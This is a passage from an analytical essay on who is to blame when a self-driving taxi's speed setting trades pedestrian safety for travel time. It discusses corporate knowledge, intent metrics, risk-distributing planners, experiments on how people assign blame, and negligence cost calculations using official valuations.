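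The taxi figures support Simons's point. The chance that the fleet will hit a child is about 0.5% over a day, 15% over a month and 99.8% over three years, though the cars drive the same way throughout. It would be odd if the company's intent depended on whether someone counted one day of driving or three years. A competitor with a tenth as many taxis would take 30 years to reach 99.8%, though it would expose each child it passed to the same danger.

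This reasoning doesn't excuse the setting, because the benefits add up across trips just as the risks do. Over a year, the fleet saves about 133,000 hours and hits two children, or one child for every 67,000 hours. The ratio of expected harm to time saved is the same for a single mile, so if the trade-off is unacceptable over a year, it was unacceptable on the first trip, and the company knew the ratio then. The fleet statistics can therefore be strong evidence of recklessness or negligence even when they don't prove intent.

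Statistical knowledge can also become specific enough to pass the Restatement's test. Suppose the company knows from its data that a hedge hides children at one school crossing, and that each taxi passing during morning drop-off has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. If 100 taxis pass during each drop-off, the expected number of children hit over 60 school days is six, and the chance of at least one is again 99.8%. Almost all the victims would be pupils at that school. If the company kept sending taxis that way, not knowing which child would be hit would be a poor defence.

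### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company knows things only through the people who work for it, and each of them may know only part of a risk. One engineer might know that children often cross a certain street, another that the car's planning software gives little weight to pedestrians hidden from view, and a manager that the next update will send more taxis down that street. Perhaps none of them realises how dangerous the combination is.

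This rarely protects the company from liability for ordinary negligence. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, and failing to pass on safety information can itself be careless.

Whether a single employee knew all the relevant facts matters more when a claim or criminal charge requires actual knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. It approved a jury instruction to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been warier. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, another federal appeals court refused to let a jury establish a company's guilty knowledge by combining what different employees innocently knew.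 The child's lawyers would have a stronger case if they found one responsible person, such as the manager who signed off the release, who had seen both the setting and the danger.

A company might also try to avoid knowledge by never running the simulation. That is no defence to negligence, which covers dangers a reasonable company would have discovered. It seems more likely to work against a charge of recklessness, because the Code requires the person to consciously disregard the risk.

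Courts deal with deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

The doctrine works better for facts about the car than for predictions of injury. Under New Jersey's criminal code, which closely follows the Model Penal Code, someone counts as knowing of a circumstance if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, but as knowing of a result only if they are aware that it is practically certain (*2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2022). A manager who strongly suspected that the planner did not account for hidden children, and avoided finding out, could therefore count as knowing about that flaw, but would not on that basis count as knowing that a taxi would hit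 a child.

Failing to calculate a crash risk is different from deliberately avoiding the calculation. The research teams whose work Knox and colleagues reviewed may never have calculated how many crashes their reward functions would allow. The same omission could be careless in a company preparing cars for public roads, but it wouldn't be wilful blindness. A manager who cancelled a simulation of children stepping into the road because the results might be used in court could be wilfully blind.

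Honest testing leaves the company with a written record of the danger, and a jury considering punitive damages may see that record as evidence of callousness. But if knowing less reduced liability, the companies that tested least would have an advantage, so courts have good reason to treat a failure to test as a fault in itself.

### Can the software intend a crash?

The taxi compared two speeds and picked one, so one might ask whether the car itself had a state of mind. Courts can't punish software, and software has no money to pay a victim. But evidence that a car acted as though it were trying to hit someone would still matter when judging the people who built it.

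Hal Ashton, in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022), adapted concepts from criminal law for programs. For direct intent, the program must have had an alternative, been able to foresee the result and aimed at it. Oblique intent covers a side effect that is almost certain but not aimed at. The taxi in the parked-cars example had neither, because it aimed to get down the street and the chance of hitting a child was tiny.

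*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure evidence of intent from a car's behaviour. The method requires a mathematical model of the actions open to the car at each moment and the probability of what happens next. It uses this model to calculate three probabilities of a collision: *P*min if the car drives as safely as possible, *P*max if it drives as dangerously as possible, and *P* for the way it actually drives.

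The difference *P*max − *P*min is the scope of agency, meaning how much the car could affect the outcome. The intention quotient places the car's driving between the two extremes:

(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

If the safest driving leads to a collision 10% of the time and the most dangerous 90% of the time, a car that collides 70% of the time has a scope of 0.8 and a quotient of 0.75. To assess a whole incident, the researchers average the quotients from successive moments, giving more weight to moments when the car had more influence.

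They tested the method on a simulated crash at a crosswalk, where the road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. To count the driving as evidence of intent, they required a quotient of at least 0.75 and a scope of at least 0.5. With the same minimum scope, a quotient of 0.25 or less counted as evidence against intent.

The first car the researchers analysed had a quotient of 0.73 but a scope of only 0.18, which meant the car could have done little to change the outcome, so they could draw no conclusion. They then varied the conditions, for example by removing the truck or making the road less slippery. Over the original crash and 20 variations, the average quotient was 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, which met both thresholds. Of two other driving programs in the same scenario, one scored 0.14, which was evidence against intent. The other remained at 0.53 after 100 scenarios,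 and they reached no verdict.

The variations are useful because a single crash may reveal little about how a car drives. For example, a car that could not have stopped on ice may show clearly how it tends to drive when the road is dry.

But the measure would not detect a risk trade like the taxi's. If the alternatives include steering at a child, driving at 30 mph scores close to the safe end of the scale. If the only alternatives are 25 and 30 mph, the taxi's quotient is 1, because it drove at the more dangerous speed, but its scope of agency is then about one in 10 million, far too low for any conclusion. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the investigator allows. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, for example, excluded driving that stops the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

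A high quotient doesn't prove purpose either. A car that ignored pedestrians and drove as fast as it could might drive almost as dangerously as possible without aiming at anyone, which in a human would be recklessness. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure what an agent believes, so it offers only incomplete evidence of intent. It also needs a correct model of the situation, which is often unavailable. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) presents the method as a tool for examining unintended harm after the fact. It seems best suited to showing that a car had a much safer option and repeatedly failed to take it.

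### Proving what the company accepted

Lawyers usually use documents and testimony to prove what a person knew, and software companies produce many documents. Each type of document has gaps that another may fill.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Who changed a setting, when, and what it was before | The reason for the change |
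| Parameter file | The weights, caps and thresholds in force on the day | How they combine on a real street |
| Simulation results | How often each setting led to a collision in tests, and who received the figures | Dangers that nobody simulated |
| Release notes | What the company said the update was for | Changes that the writer left out or described vaguely |
| Vehicle log | What the car detected, estimated and did before the crash | Anything it did not save, and why the designers accepted the risk |

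Suppose the version history shows that an engineer doubled the penalty for delay in March, after which the taxi began driving at 30 mph instead of 25. A simulation report from the same week gives the expected collisions at both speeds, and the manager who approved the change received a copy. The release notes describe the change as "smoother progress on residential streets". Together, these records would be good evidence that the company knowingly traded safety for time, which the parameter file alone would not show because it records only the penalty's value.

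Investigators could also replay the crash with the old setting. If the earlier version slows to 25 mph and stops short of the child, the change in March was a cause of the injury. If both versions hit the child, the change may have been unwise without causing this injury.

Self-driving cars may not save enough data to replay a crash. Cooper and Levy point out that logging uses computing power the car needs for driving, and that recording every event correctly is hard when many sensors and computers work at once. Federal guidance from 2016 called for vehicles to record all the information relevant to an event. Cooper and Levy want regulators to define this requirement precisely before cars go on the market, so that the records are detailed enough to reconstruct a crash.

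Cooper and Levy also call on computer scientists to build tools that would let regulators see how a car balances the accuracy of its decisions against their speed. After a crash, such a tool could show how much the sensors disagreed and for how long. Without one, a manufacturer might blame a software bug on the unavoidable limits of sensing. Their worry has a precedent in Volkswagen, which used software to misrepresent the emissions of its diesel cars. The same tools could help regulators examine the weights a car gives to risk and delay, since a company that chose those weights badly might prefer to call the crash a bug.

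Even complete records can be expensive to interpret. Cooper and Levy expect cases about alleged design defects to need experts from several fields, and hope clearer tools would let less specialised people judge some of them. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld (2026) reports that many tort scholars think AI decisions are so opaque that proving negligence or a defect will usually be infeasible.

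That pessimism fits a learned policy better than a planner with an explicit cost function. With an explicit cost function, the child's lawyers can read the collision weight in a file and ask the engineer who set it what it was for. In an American lawsuit they can demand such files before trial, and the European Union's new product liability rules also include duties to disclose evidence. With a learned policy, the lawyers may have to rely on test results to show what the company knew.

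## Whether it is wrong to put others at risk to save time

A company may have done nothing wrong even if its records show that it knowingly accepted more danger so that its taxis could drive faster. Everyone who drives puts other people at some risk to save time, and hardly anyone thinks all driving is wrong. Before asking who deserves blame for the 30 mph setting, we need to know whether the company was entitled to choose it.

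Smith thought crash dilemmas were overhyped. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich takes a similar view in a popular essay, arguing that the hard questions come from mundane situations such as approaching a crosswalk. He concludes that the city or society has to agree on the answers because they affect everyone in the city. One driver's habits at a crosswalk make little difference overall, but a fleet applies the same rule at every crosswalk, so a small change in the rule can lead to many more or fewer injuries.

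### The case for driving at 30 mph

A defender of the setting could argue like this:

- Everyone gains from quick travel, including people who are on foot today and in a taxi tomorrow.
- The danger to each person is tiny, and everyone on the streets shares it.
- Human drivers pass parked cars at 30 mph every day, and few people condemn them.
- If everyone gains and nobody faces more than a tiny risk, a company may do what human drivers do.

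The argument appeals partly because a flat ban on endangering others would be unworkable, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether, if a harm would violate someone's rights, exposing them to even a slight chance of it does too. If it does, nobody could drive through a town without wronging everyone who lives there. Requiring consent doesn't help, because each resident could then veto everyone else's driving.

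It is just as hard to find a probability below which imposing a risk is acceptable. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, most people would condemn driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but accept a chance of 1 in 1 billion. The taxi's illustrative figure of 1 in 10 million per mile lies between the two. Nozick doubted that any particular probability could mark the boundary, since people who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights.

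Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, which holds unless something outweighs it. It is hard to say when something does, but part of the answer is that people exchange risks, as when two neighbours both drive and endanger each other. On this view, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

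This test is stricter than asking whether total benefits exceed total risks. Hansson's lecture slides at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, list that approach among the "myths" of risk. Suppose the choice is between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so comparing totals favours putting the one person at risk. Many people would think it fairer to spread the danger.

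Hansson's test also weakens the comparison with human drivers. A father who passes parked cars at 30 mph endangers other people's children, and their parents' driving endangers his. There is no such exchange of risk between the taxi company and the child on the pavement. The company also has estimates of the danger, which the father does not. Nor is a habit right just because people tolerate it. They may put up with drivers who rush past a school only because nobody can watch them all.

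### The case against

An opponent could reply with three claims:

- The passenger gets the 24 seconds, while the child gets the danger.
- The child never agreed to this.
- Saving a little time for a great many people can't make up for killing or maiming one.

In *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study, eight experts on self-driving cars said that a vehicle should protect a person beside the road ahead of its occupant, because the occupant had chosen to take the risk of travelling. They held this view even when the interviewers changed the number and ages of the people involved. One applied it even to children in the car, since their parents had accepted the risk for them.

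Injuring the child may also differ morally from delaying the passenger, apart from how bad each outcome is. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An automated car could ram the motorcyclist and save the pedestrians, or brake and let them die. Keeling thinks that braking is permissible although more people die, which suggests that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The taxi harms the child if it drives at 30 mph, whereas at 25 mph it only fails to give its passenger a quicker trip.

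Keeling uses the example to defend imaginary dilemmas against Himmelreich and others. One objection is that the outcomes in these dilemmas are known for certain, while real driving involves probabilities. Keeling replies that a planner can't weigh the probabilities of outcomes until somebody has decided what makes an outcome bad, and that simple cases can help with that decision. This seems right, though such cases can't show how much risk is justified to save a given number of seconds.

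The claim about small savings is the hardest to assess. In the illustrative fleet, which hits two children a year, the faster setting saves about 67,000 hours for each child hit. But that total consists of ten million separate savings of 24 seconds, and nobody gains an extra year of life. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made a similar point by imagining a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. He thought the station should rescue the technician at once, even if this interrupted the match for millions of viewers, because no single viewer would lose much.

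Applied strictly to driving, this reasoning would also forbid 25 mph, since cars would still hit some children at that speed. The defender can answer that, before any crash, each of the city's 100,000 children has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being hit in a year, so the company isn't choosing between its passengers and a known child. Parents accept comparable dangers when they drive their own children for convenience.

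One way to test that answer is to ask whether the exchange is good for each person. If the city has a million residents who share the saved time equally, each gains about eight minutes a year. Few parents would accept a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of a taxi hitting their child in return for eight minutes each. The exchange is even worse for a family that never takes taxis, because it bears the risk but saves no time.

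The company also has better options than driving at one speed everywhere. Suppose nearly all the danger arises on a twentieth of the miles, such as those near schools in the afternoon. Slowing to 25 mph only there would add an average of 1.2 seconds per mile over all the miles driven. A company that refused would be exposing children to a danger it could remove with almost no delay, and neither the value of mobility nor the habits of human drivers would justify that. The purpose of the speed also matters, since an ambulance taking the same risk may be saving its patient's life.

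### The German commission and Vision Zero

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) discusses three that bear on risk trade-offs. Under rule 2, licensing is justifiable only if the system promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, a risk that technology can't yet remove may be acceptable if the balance is positive. Rule 9 rejects offsetting one life against another in an unavoidable crash, and it rejects sacrificing bystanders for those who benefit from the vehicle.

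The commission also wanted designers to prevent critical situations from arising, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The center's article raises the problem that passengers are always among those "involved in the generation of mobility risks", so the rules might require a car to protect a pedestrian even if that harms its own passenger. Buyers may not want such a car, but the same reasoning supports the child's complaint against the taxi, since the passenger's trip created the danger.

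A positive balance of risks is an easier test to meet, because a fleet can pass it on its overall safety record while keeping a 30 mph setting that nobody could justify on its own. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, therefore treat a positive balance as necessary but not enough. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They argue that saving 1,000 lives doesn't entitle anyone to commit one homicide.

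Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. He has urged engineers to treat these choices as risk management and compare the total risk of each option, which makes the trade-off explicit and lets people correct it. But the total risk can fall while some people's risk rises. A car driving between a large truck and a small car might lower the total by moving away from the truck, toward the small car. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have more crashes and truck drivers fewer, without either group having been asked.

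A good overall safety record can also hide a feature that makes a car less safe, a problem Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. If a maker fits better emergency braking, which prevents crashes, and then adds a feature that causes some, the car may still be safer than average but less safe than it would be without that feature. They cite Goodall's estimate that early users of one driver assistance feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment for other factors. A robotaxi company would be giving up safety in the same way if it used its cars' quick reactions to justify driving faster past parked cars.

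Vision Zero, which Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997, starts from the view that no one should die or be seriously injured in road traffic and that mobility can't compensate for such harm. Its early advocates based speed limits on what the human body can survive. Where cars and pedestrians mix, they recommended at most 30 km/h, or about 19 mph. At that speed, the taxi in the parked-cars example would stop in about 9 metres, but it would take 193 seconds instead of 120 to drive a mile.

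Vision Zero also gives the designers of roads and vehicles the ultimate responsibility for safety. Road users must follow the rules, but if they predictably fail to, the designers have to do more. On this view, the design should allow for a child running into the road. The German commission shares the long-term aim of preventing all harm to people but accepts some risk in the meantime.

Even Vision Zero trades some safety for speed in practice. With the same braking as before, a taxi travelling at 30 km/h would hit a child who stepped out 5 metres ahead at about 27 km/h (17 mph). Only a much lower speed would prevent the collision. The policy is more useful as a demand to keep reducing the danger than as a test, because no moving car could pass it today.

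### Writing the principles into a planner

Engineers have to turn principles like these into numbers before a car can follow them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that distributes risk among the people around the car. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user it has detected. It sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, then scores the others with a cost function for risk, comfort and progress, so saving time can count in favour of a path only if its risk is acceptable. If no path stays within the limit, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk.

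The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, using crash statistics and the speeds, masses and angle of the collision. It leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age. The calculation includes the change in each party's speed, which is the closing speed multiplied by the other party's share of the combined mass. If a two-tonne taxi hits a 30 kg child at 18 mph, the child's speed changes by about 17.7 mph and the taxi's by about 0.3 mph, which the passenger might hardly feel.

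The cost of risk combines four principles. The planner is designed to lower the average risk, reduce differences in risk between people, and limit the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It also gives less weight to the risk to road users who are responsible for creating danger. The table applies the first two principles, weighted equally, to a made-up case with a passenger, a cyclist and a pedestrian. Risks are in arbitrary units.

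| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Average risk | Average difference between pairs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

The planner would choose path C, which puts slightly more risk on the passenger and much less on the others. But if C were blocked, it would choose B over A, although B is more dangerous for the passenger and no safer for anyone else. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this example, the planner would not choose B over A if the designers gave equality less than half the weight they gave average risk.

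Discounting the risk to people who break traffic rules is also awkward. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to discourage pedestrians from stepping out and counting on the car to stop, and they always kept the discount below 100%. They admit that the software can't tell a careless person from one running for their life. A small child might lose protection just as an adult showing off would, because the planner deliberately ignores age.

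Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran each in 2,000 simulated scenarios and examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at significantly lower risk. In the simulated crashes, however, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with both planners, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes. The other road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility principle.

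The researchers gave all the principles equal weight for the test but did not recommend any weights or a maximum acceptable risk for real cars. They wanted road users to agree on both. A company using the planner would still need to decide how much extra danger to a pedestrian is acceptable to save 24 seconds.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner assesses risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have its path precisely planned, while that driver is unaware of it. They call risk asymmetric when it differs between the two parties like this. They also say that the earlier planner neglected differences in collision severity, but this seems too harsh, since its formula assigns nearly all the change in speed to the child.

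Their own planner can minimise the risk from the car's perspective (the egoistic setting), the risk from everyone else's (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). They tested these settings in 683 scenarios at a T-junction, a merging point and a highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two, to cover three levels of other road users' uncertainty about what the car would do next.

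The collective setting raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting produced the highest overall risk because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently protecting others much better. At the T-junction, the car typically turned in front of an approaching vehicle under the egoistic setting but waited under the other two.

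Sharing risk more fairly barely slowed the car. In every group of scenarios, the average distance travelled under the collective setting was within 2% of the egoistic figure. At the merging point, the car went 1.7% farther than under the egoistic setting when others could predict its movements well, because it could safely take a narrower gap, and 1% less far when they couldn't. This is evidence that a company can avoid selfish driving without holding up traffic.

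The percentages describe risk as the planner measures it, which may not translate directly into injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty levels by hand, and the simulated traffic didn't respond to the car. Neither this planner nor the earlier one protects a child hidden from view unless its designers have allowed for that possibility.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

If the trade was wrong, somebody would seem to be at fault. But some philosophers worry that harm caused by autonomous machines can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 when writing about machines that learn. For the taxi, the reasoning would go as follows. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. The passenger had no control. The engineers were elsewhere and couldn't have foreseen that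 this child would step out on this street. The car can't deserve blame, because it doesn't understand right and wrong. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm.

The argument's weak point is its claim about the engineers. They controlled the rule the taxi followed and could foresee the kind of crash it would cause. Hansson contrasts throwing a brick down at someone with throwing it from a high building without checking whether anyone is below. The careless thrower doesn't know whom the brick will hit, if anyone, but nobody would say this leaves a gap in responsibility. A manager who approves the 30 mph setting after seeing the collision figures has even less of an excuse, having been told roughly how often someone will be hit.

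Some people who build and regulate these cars reason in the same way. *'That's just weird'*, published in November 2025, reports interviews with 46 experts who had experience of developing, deploying or regulating automated vehicles. Sixteen said that a car's fatal decisions come from outside the car, and several of them named its programmers or designers. One expert said that the designers make the decisions, not the AI. The other 30 did not raise the subject, so the interviews don't show how many would disagree.

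A gap in responsibility is more plausible when nobody chose the driving behavior, as when Sisask and colleagues' learned policy drove past waiting pedestrians. But a company that puts such a policy on the road can deserve blame whether it ignored the test results or never tested. If even careful testing would have missed the problem, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that is also true of many accidents that don't involve software. The absence of blame is a troubling gap only if someone should have been answerable and the company arranged its work so that no one was.

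### Engineers, managers, passengers and regulators

In a large company, it is often hard to assign blame because too many people contributed. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Suppose a director demands quicker trips, an engineer doubles the software's penalty for delay, a tester reports the added collisions and a manager approves the release. If a crash follows, each can point to someone else who might have prevented it.

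More than one person can be fully to blame for the same decision. If two managers both knew the figures and either could have stopped the release, each is fully to blame for letting it go ahead. A tester who reported the danger may have done everything the job required. A director who never saw the cost function can still be at fault for demanding speed without asking how it would affect safety. Naming one person who must approve settings that trade safety for speed makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else has checked.

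Passengers in an ordinary self-driving taxi do nothing wrong by wanting to arrive quickly, because they don't know how its software weighs time against risk and they reasonably rely on the company to limit that risk. If the app offered a "hurry" button and explained that it made the car more dangerous to pedestrians, a passenger who pressed it would share the blame. The company would still be to blame for offering the choice.

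A regulator can also share responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that speed limits already imply a judgement about how much danger to accept to keep traffic moving. But a 30 mph limit permits that speed without recommending it beside a row of vans outside a school. If the regulator saw the expected collisions at both speeds and approved the faster setting, it made much the same choice as the company's manager. If the company supplied only its overall crash record, the regulator had no chance to judge the setting. Either way, the company is still to blame, because it could have slowed its cars without anyone's permission.

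### The taxi that hit someone

Thousands of taxis may use the same setting on similar streets, yet only one hits a child. It would be strange to say that its engineers acted worse on that trip than on the others. In 1976, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term "moral luck" for cases where people's moral standing seems to depend on things outside their control, such as whether a child steps out.

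Judging a decision only by its outcome has odd consequences. Hansson describes a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load unless someone reinforces it. If nobody does and the bridge happens to hold, the decision was right by that standard, though most people would call it reckless and lucky. By the same reasoning, if the 30 mph setting was wrong, it was also wrong on every trip without an accident.

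Luck matters much less for a large fleet, which will probably hit a child within a year. The competitor with a tenth as many taxis has only an 18% chance of doing so, so a small fleet's clean record is weak evidence that its setting is good.

The crash still matters because the company now owes the injured child compensation, care and an honest explanation, which it did not owe to children who got home safely. It also has new evidence of the danger, so keeping the setting after the crash would be worse than choosing it originally. But someone judging the original choice should look at what the company knew and what else it could have done, which were the same whether or not a child was there.

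### How people assign blame in experiments

Ordinary judgements of blame can't settle who deserves it, but they show whether people find the responsibility gap convincing. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger experiments, in which 2,647 people were asked to investigate a collision at a busy intersection. Some were told the vehicle was a self-driving car, and others that it was a taxi with a human driver. After a deliberately vague description, they rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the self-driving car an average of 64.0 and the human driver 59.8. After they learned about intentions, foreseeability and attempts to prevent the crash, the two averages no longer differed significantly.

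The company's blame rating differed far more, at 68.4 when the car drove itself and 34.8 when a person drove. The injured person also got somewhat more blame in the self-driving case, 26.3 against 20.9. People still blamed someone when there was no human driver. They blamed the driver or car less if it had tried to prevent the crash, which suggests that a company would look worse if it had ignored an easy precaution.

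McManus, Mesick and Rutchick also found that blame can shift towards companies. In their experiments, participants blamed a driver more than a user of an automated vehicle. As the human became less involved, or was unaware of the programming that led to the harm, blame shifted to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The taxi passenger is in a similar position, knowing nothing about the cost function.

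In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants rated how much five parties were to blame for crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they blamed the user little and the manufacturer and the government a lot. The severity of the crash did not change how they blamed different types of vehicle, but they blamed the government more when the outcome was severe. This is only limited evidence of moral luck in public opinion, because every scenario involved a crash.

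Researchers disagree about whether people blame a machine more than a human. In a survey of 420 people on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, 56% assigned no responsibility to a self-driving car, while 42% assigned none to a human driver in the same situation. This could mean that people are more forgiving of machines, or that many don't think a machine can be responsible for anything. In three experiments reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether it was a human or a machine. When one party got more blame, the other got less.

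When a human and an automated system shared control and both made mistakes, people tended to blame the human more, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. A company may therefore be blamed less for a car with driver assistance than for a driverless taxi, even if both take the same risk to save the same amount of time.

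A larger experiment in South Korea, registered by Cho and colleagues (2026) as *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, could help explain the conflicting results. Each of its 6,200 participants divides responsibility between the parties in six animated crashes. The researchers vary whether the defendant's car drives itself and whether safety technology could have prevented the crash. Of the participants, 2,000 judge the crashes in everyday rather than legal language. The registration, last updated in March 2026, lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

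## Reasonable care: weighing saved time against added danger

If the child's family sues the taxi company for negligence, the court will have to decide whether a reasonable company would have driven past the parked cars more slowly. The best-known way to frame that question comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone on the barge depended on the probability *P* that it would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B* of the precaution. An owner who skips a precaution is careless if

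*B* < *P* × *L*

For the taxi, *B* is the delay from driving at 25 mph instead of 30, and *P* × *L* is the harm the slower speed would prevent.

English judges weigh similar factors, usually without a formula. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), Lord Justice Asquith remarked that limiting every train to 5 mph would reduce accidents but slow national life intolerably. A court in England or the United States may therefore accept that saving time justifies some danger. American juries tend to dislike companies that put a price on lives, so a defence lawyer may not want to present the calculation openly. Doing the calculation is still a good way to find out what an argument about reasonable speed depends on.

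### The price of 24 seconds

Driving at 25 mph instead of 30 mph adds 24 seconds to each mile, or about 67,000 hours over 10 million miles. At $20 an hour, that delay costs about $1.3 million. If preventing a death is worth $14 million, reasonable care requires the company to choose the slower speed as long as it prevents at least about 0.1 deaths over that distance, or one death per 100 million miles.

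The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) publishes values that can replace these round numbers. Its *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values an hour of one person's travel at $21.80 and preventing a death at $13.7 million, both for a base year of 2024. The second figure, the value of a statistical life, reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the worth of a particular person. For example, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $14.2 million for 2025, because the value changes from year to year with prices and real incomes.

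California's transport department, Caltrans, values time lower, at $16.45 an hour in 2021 dollars. The table pairs this figure with the federal value of a statistical life for 2021.

| Values used | Cost of the delay | Deaths the slower speed must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $20 an hour, $14 million per death | $1.33 million | 0.095 |
| USDOT: $21.80 an hour, $13.7 million per death, one passenger | $1.45 million | 0.106 |
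| The same, with 1.52 people in the car | $2.21 million | 0.161 |
| Caltrans: $16.45 an hour, with USDOT's $11.8 million per death | $1.10 million | 0.093 |

The number of people in the car matters more than the choice between state and federal values. USDOT's average of 1.52 people is for ordinary cars and includes the driver, so it is probably too high for a driverless taxi. A taxi driving to a pickup has no passengers to delay, though a slower trip makes the customer wait slightly longer.

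Under the federal values, one death counts as much as 628,000 hours of travel, or about 72 years of one person's time. A planner that assigns 1 point to each second of delay would therefore need to assign about 2.3 billion points to a death. The million-point penalty in the earlier example is far too small for a collision that is likely to kill someone.

### Adding the injuries

Most children hit at low speed survive, so a calculation based on deaths alone leaves out much of the harm. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, use average crash costs from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $42,000 for a minor one. The figure for a death is far below USDOT's because these are economic costs, such as medical bills and lost earnings. If the same proportions apply on USDOT's scale,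 a serious injury (about 9% of the figure for a death) comes to roughly $1.2 million and a minor one (about 2%) to roughly $310,000.

Suppose 5% of the children whom a taxi hits at 18 mph die, 25% have serious injuries and the rest have minor ones. The average loss is then about $1.2 million per child. In the earlier illustration, taxis on the faster setting hit one extra child every 10 million miles, so *P* × *L* is $1.2 million. The delay costs more, at $1.45 million, so the company would seem entitled to drive at 30 mph.

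That answer is wrong because it counts only the collisions that the slower speed avoids. A car travelling at the slower speed still hits a child who steps out 10 metres ahead, but at about 18 mph instead of 26. Suppose there are two such children every 10 million miles, and the gentler impact lowers each one's chance of dying by four percentage points. That reduction is worth about $0.55 million per child and brings the total benefit of slowing down to $2.3 million, so the company now has a duty to use the slower speed.

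All these injury rates are invented, and a real case would need evidence for each. But an expert witness who counted only avoided collisions would miss almost half the benefit in this example, and might reach the opposite conclusion about negligence.

### One precaution at a time

The company could also slow its cars only on the riskiest 5% of miles, such as those near schools in the afternoon. Suppose this would prevent 95% of the harm that slowing down everywhere would prevent.

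| Speed | Lost time | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph everywhere | $0 | $4.70 million | $4.70 million |
| 25 mph on the riskiest twentieth, 30 mph elsewhere | $0.07 million | $2.52 million | $2.59 million |
| 25 mph everywhere | $1.45 million | $2.40 million | $3.85 million |

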